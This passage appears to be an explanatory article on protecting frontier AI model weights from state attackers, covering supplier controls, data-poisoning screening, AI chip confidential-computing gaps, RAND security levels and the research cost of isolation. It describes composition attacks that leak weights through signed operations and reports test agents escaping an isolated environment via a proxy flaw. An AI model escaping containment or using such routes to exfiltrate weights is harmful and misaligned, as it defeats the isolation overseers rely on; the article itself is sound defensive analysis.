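The wider internal network could still connect several sites. At each connection, traffic would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers in sequence, under the NSA's "Rule of Two" principle. An attacker with a backdoor in one device, like the one in Juniper's firewalls, would find only data that the other device had already encrypted. However, the draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers, which may still use the same chip or software library.

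Most of the supplier controls come from existing NIST guidance. The lab would rank its suppliers by importance, assess them continuously, screen their developers, and require the suppliers to impose the same terms on their subcontractors. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, it would test a sample, for instance by trying to load unsigned firmware or read protected memory. It would use several suppliers "where feasible", which is a large exception because the AI chip market is so concentrated.

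Thiergart and colleagues also treat outside data as part of the supply chain that an attacker could tamper with. Under their plan, new training data would stay in a separate area until automated tools had screened it and people had reviewed anything suspicious. They admit that nobody can yet reliably detect data poisoned by a skilled attacker, so this screening is the least certain part of the plan.

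### What current AI chips can't do

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. The weights would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt them internally and re-encrypt any data before the server could read it. An implant in the operating system or the BMC could then interrupt the work but not read the weights. This is a form of confidential computing, which RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported as a strategic next step for protecting weights.

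According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips can't fully protect themselves if the server's main processor is compromised, because they rely on it to keep their memory separate and check their code. The draft adds that manufacturers don't design against physical attacks, which researchers have already used to extract attestation keys from main processors.

The third gap involves composition attacks, in which an attacker combines operations that are each harmless on their own. Suppose the lab has approved one operation that copies a block of data to a work area and another that sends out the work area's contents. Neither reveals the weights in normal use. But a compromised server could run the first on a block of weights, then the second, and repeat until it had sent out the whole model. Checking the signature on each operation wouldn't help, because both signatures are valid.

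One possible solution is for the chip's firmware to accept operations only in an approved order, as in a research design called Ascend-CC. Another is to merge several operations into one larger program and check that it can't leak data, alone or in combination with other programs. The second approach doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it complicates the lab's software.

Closing the other gaps requires new hardware. Designing security features into a chip takes years, so labs have to ask for them long before they place an order. A lab would still have to trust the manufacturer, since someone who alters a chip in the factory could bypass all its protections.

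### Would isolation hold against a state?

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, who disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The experts also disagreed about limits on outbound data, which supporters thought were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, and opponents thought were ineffective and would seriously disrupt it.

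The optimists seem too confident in level 3. Its supplier rules are mostly inventories and reviews, but the SVR entered Microsoft and FireEye through a well-known product from an established company. Level 3 also restricts access to the weights, which might have stopped a theft, but two layers of defence leave little room for error against an attacker who knows of several undisclosed vulnerabilities.

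Pessimists are probably right that a sufficiently determined state could eventually get in, though this is hard to test because the most successful operations remain secret. But even skilled attackers can't send 2 terabytes over a 1-megabit-per-second link in a week. The state would have to find another route out, steal a drive or recruit an employee, all of which put its own people at greater risk than a remote attack. Isolation is therefore worth having even if it can't make theft impossible.

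Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. He wants the US government to test small secure facilities first, then help build full-size ones for tens of billions of dollars. He also proposes that the government map AI supply chains, including shipping routes, and consider keeping a list of trusted suppliers.

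Another objection is that the lab also has to buy its isolation equipment from suppliers. Juniper's firewalls, for example, were supposed to protect networks. According to OpenAI (2026), a flaw in a third-party package proxy let the company's test agents get out of an isolated environment in July 2026. An internal mirror for approved packages is the same kind of product, so a lab should give it no access to anything else and treat it as a possible way out.

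This objection is much stronger for complicated devices, such as a firewall with millions of lines of code, than for simple ones, such as a slow cable with no code. At level 4, RAND wants every connection to the weights to pass through specialised hardware that does very little and can't run arbitrary programs. At level 5, it adds formal verification, a mathematical proof that the most important hardware behaves as its design specifies. Both measures leave less room to hide a backdoor, though the lab still relies on its suppliers.

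The lab can also test the isolation from inside. RAND suggests running a program alongside the weights to constantly try to copy itself and contact a server on the internet. If it succeeds, the lab has found a hole before an attacker does. Human testers should also try to get out, because the program tries only the routes its developers thought of. Even if every attempt fails, there could still be a backdoor that opens only for a secret signal.

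### The cost to research

Isolation slows down the lab's own staff. An engineer might normally try ten versions of a training program in a day, each based on the result of the last. If the lab needs a day to test and sign each version, the same work takes ten days. The SL5 draft reduces this problem by letting researchers run unreviewed experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, but those experiments can't read the most sensitive weights directly.

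Training across several sites would suffer even more. Machines in different buildings normally exchange updates far too often for anyone to carry them on drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one exchange a day, but acknowledge that their draft rules might make it impossible to spread training over several sites. A lab that has already divided its chips between cities might have to choose between following the rules and training its largest models.

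OpenAI reported that the stricter controls it introduced after the July incident came "at the cost of research velocity". Nevo argues that competition discourages labs from accepting such slowdowns alone, because a rival that spends less on security can move faster. A lab also bears only part of the harm if somebody steals or sabotages its model. Protecting research ideas is even more disruptive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels of protection to change how a whole organisation works, with limits on researchers' travel and communication, and think some measures may require government help.

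Nevo proposes developing the tools now and deciding later when to use them. That makes sense for new chips and buildings, which take years. Labs could introduce other measures immediately with little disruption. Old checkpoints, for example, rarely need to leave the building, so a lab could strictly limit outbound data from the servers that store them without slowing down much research.
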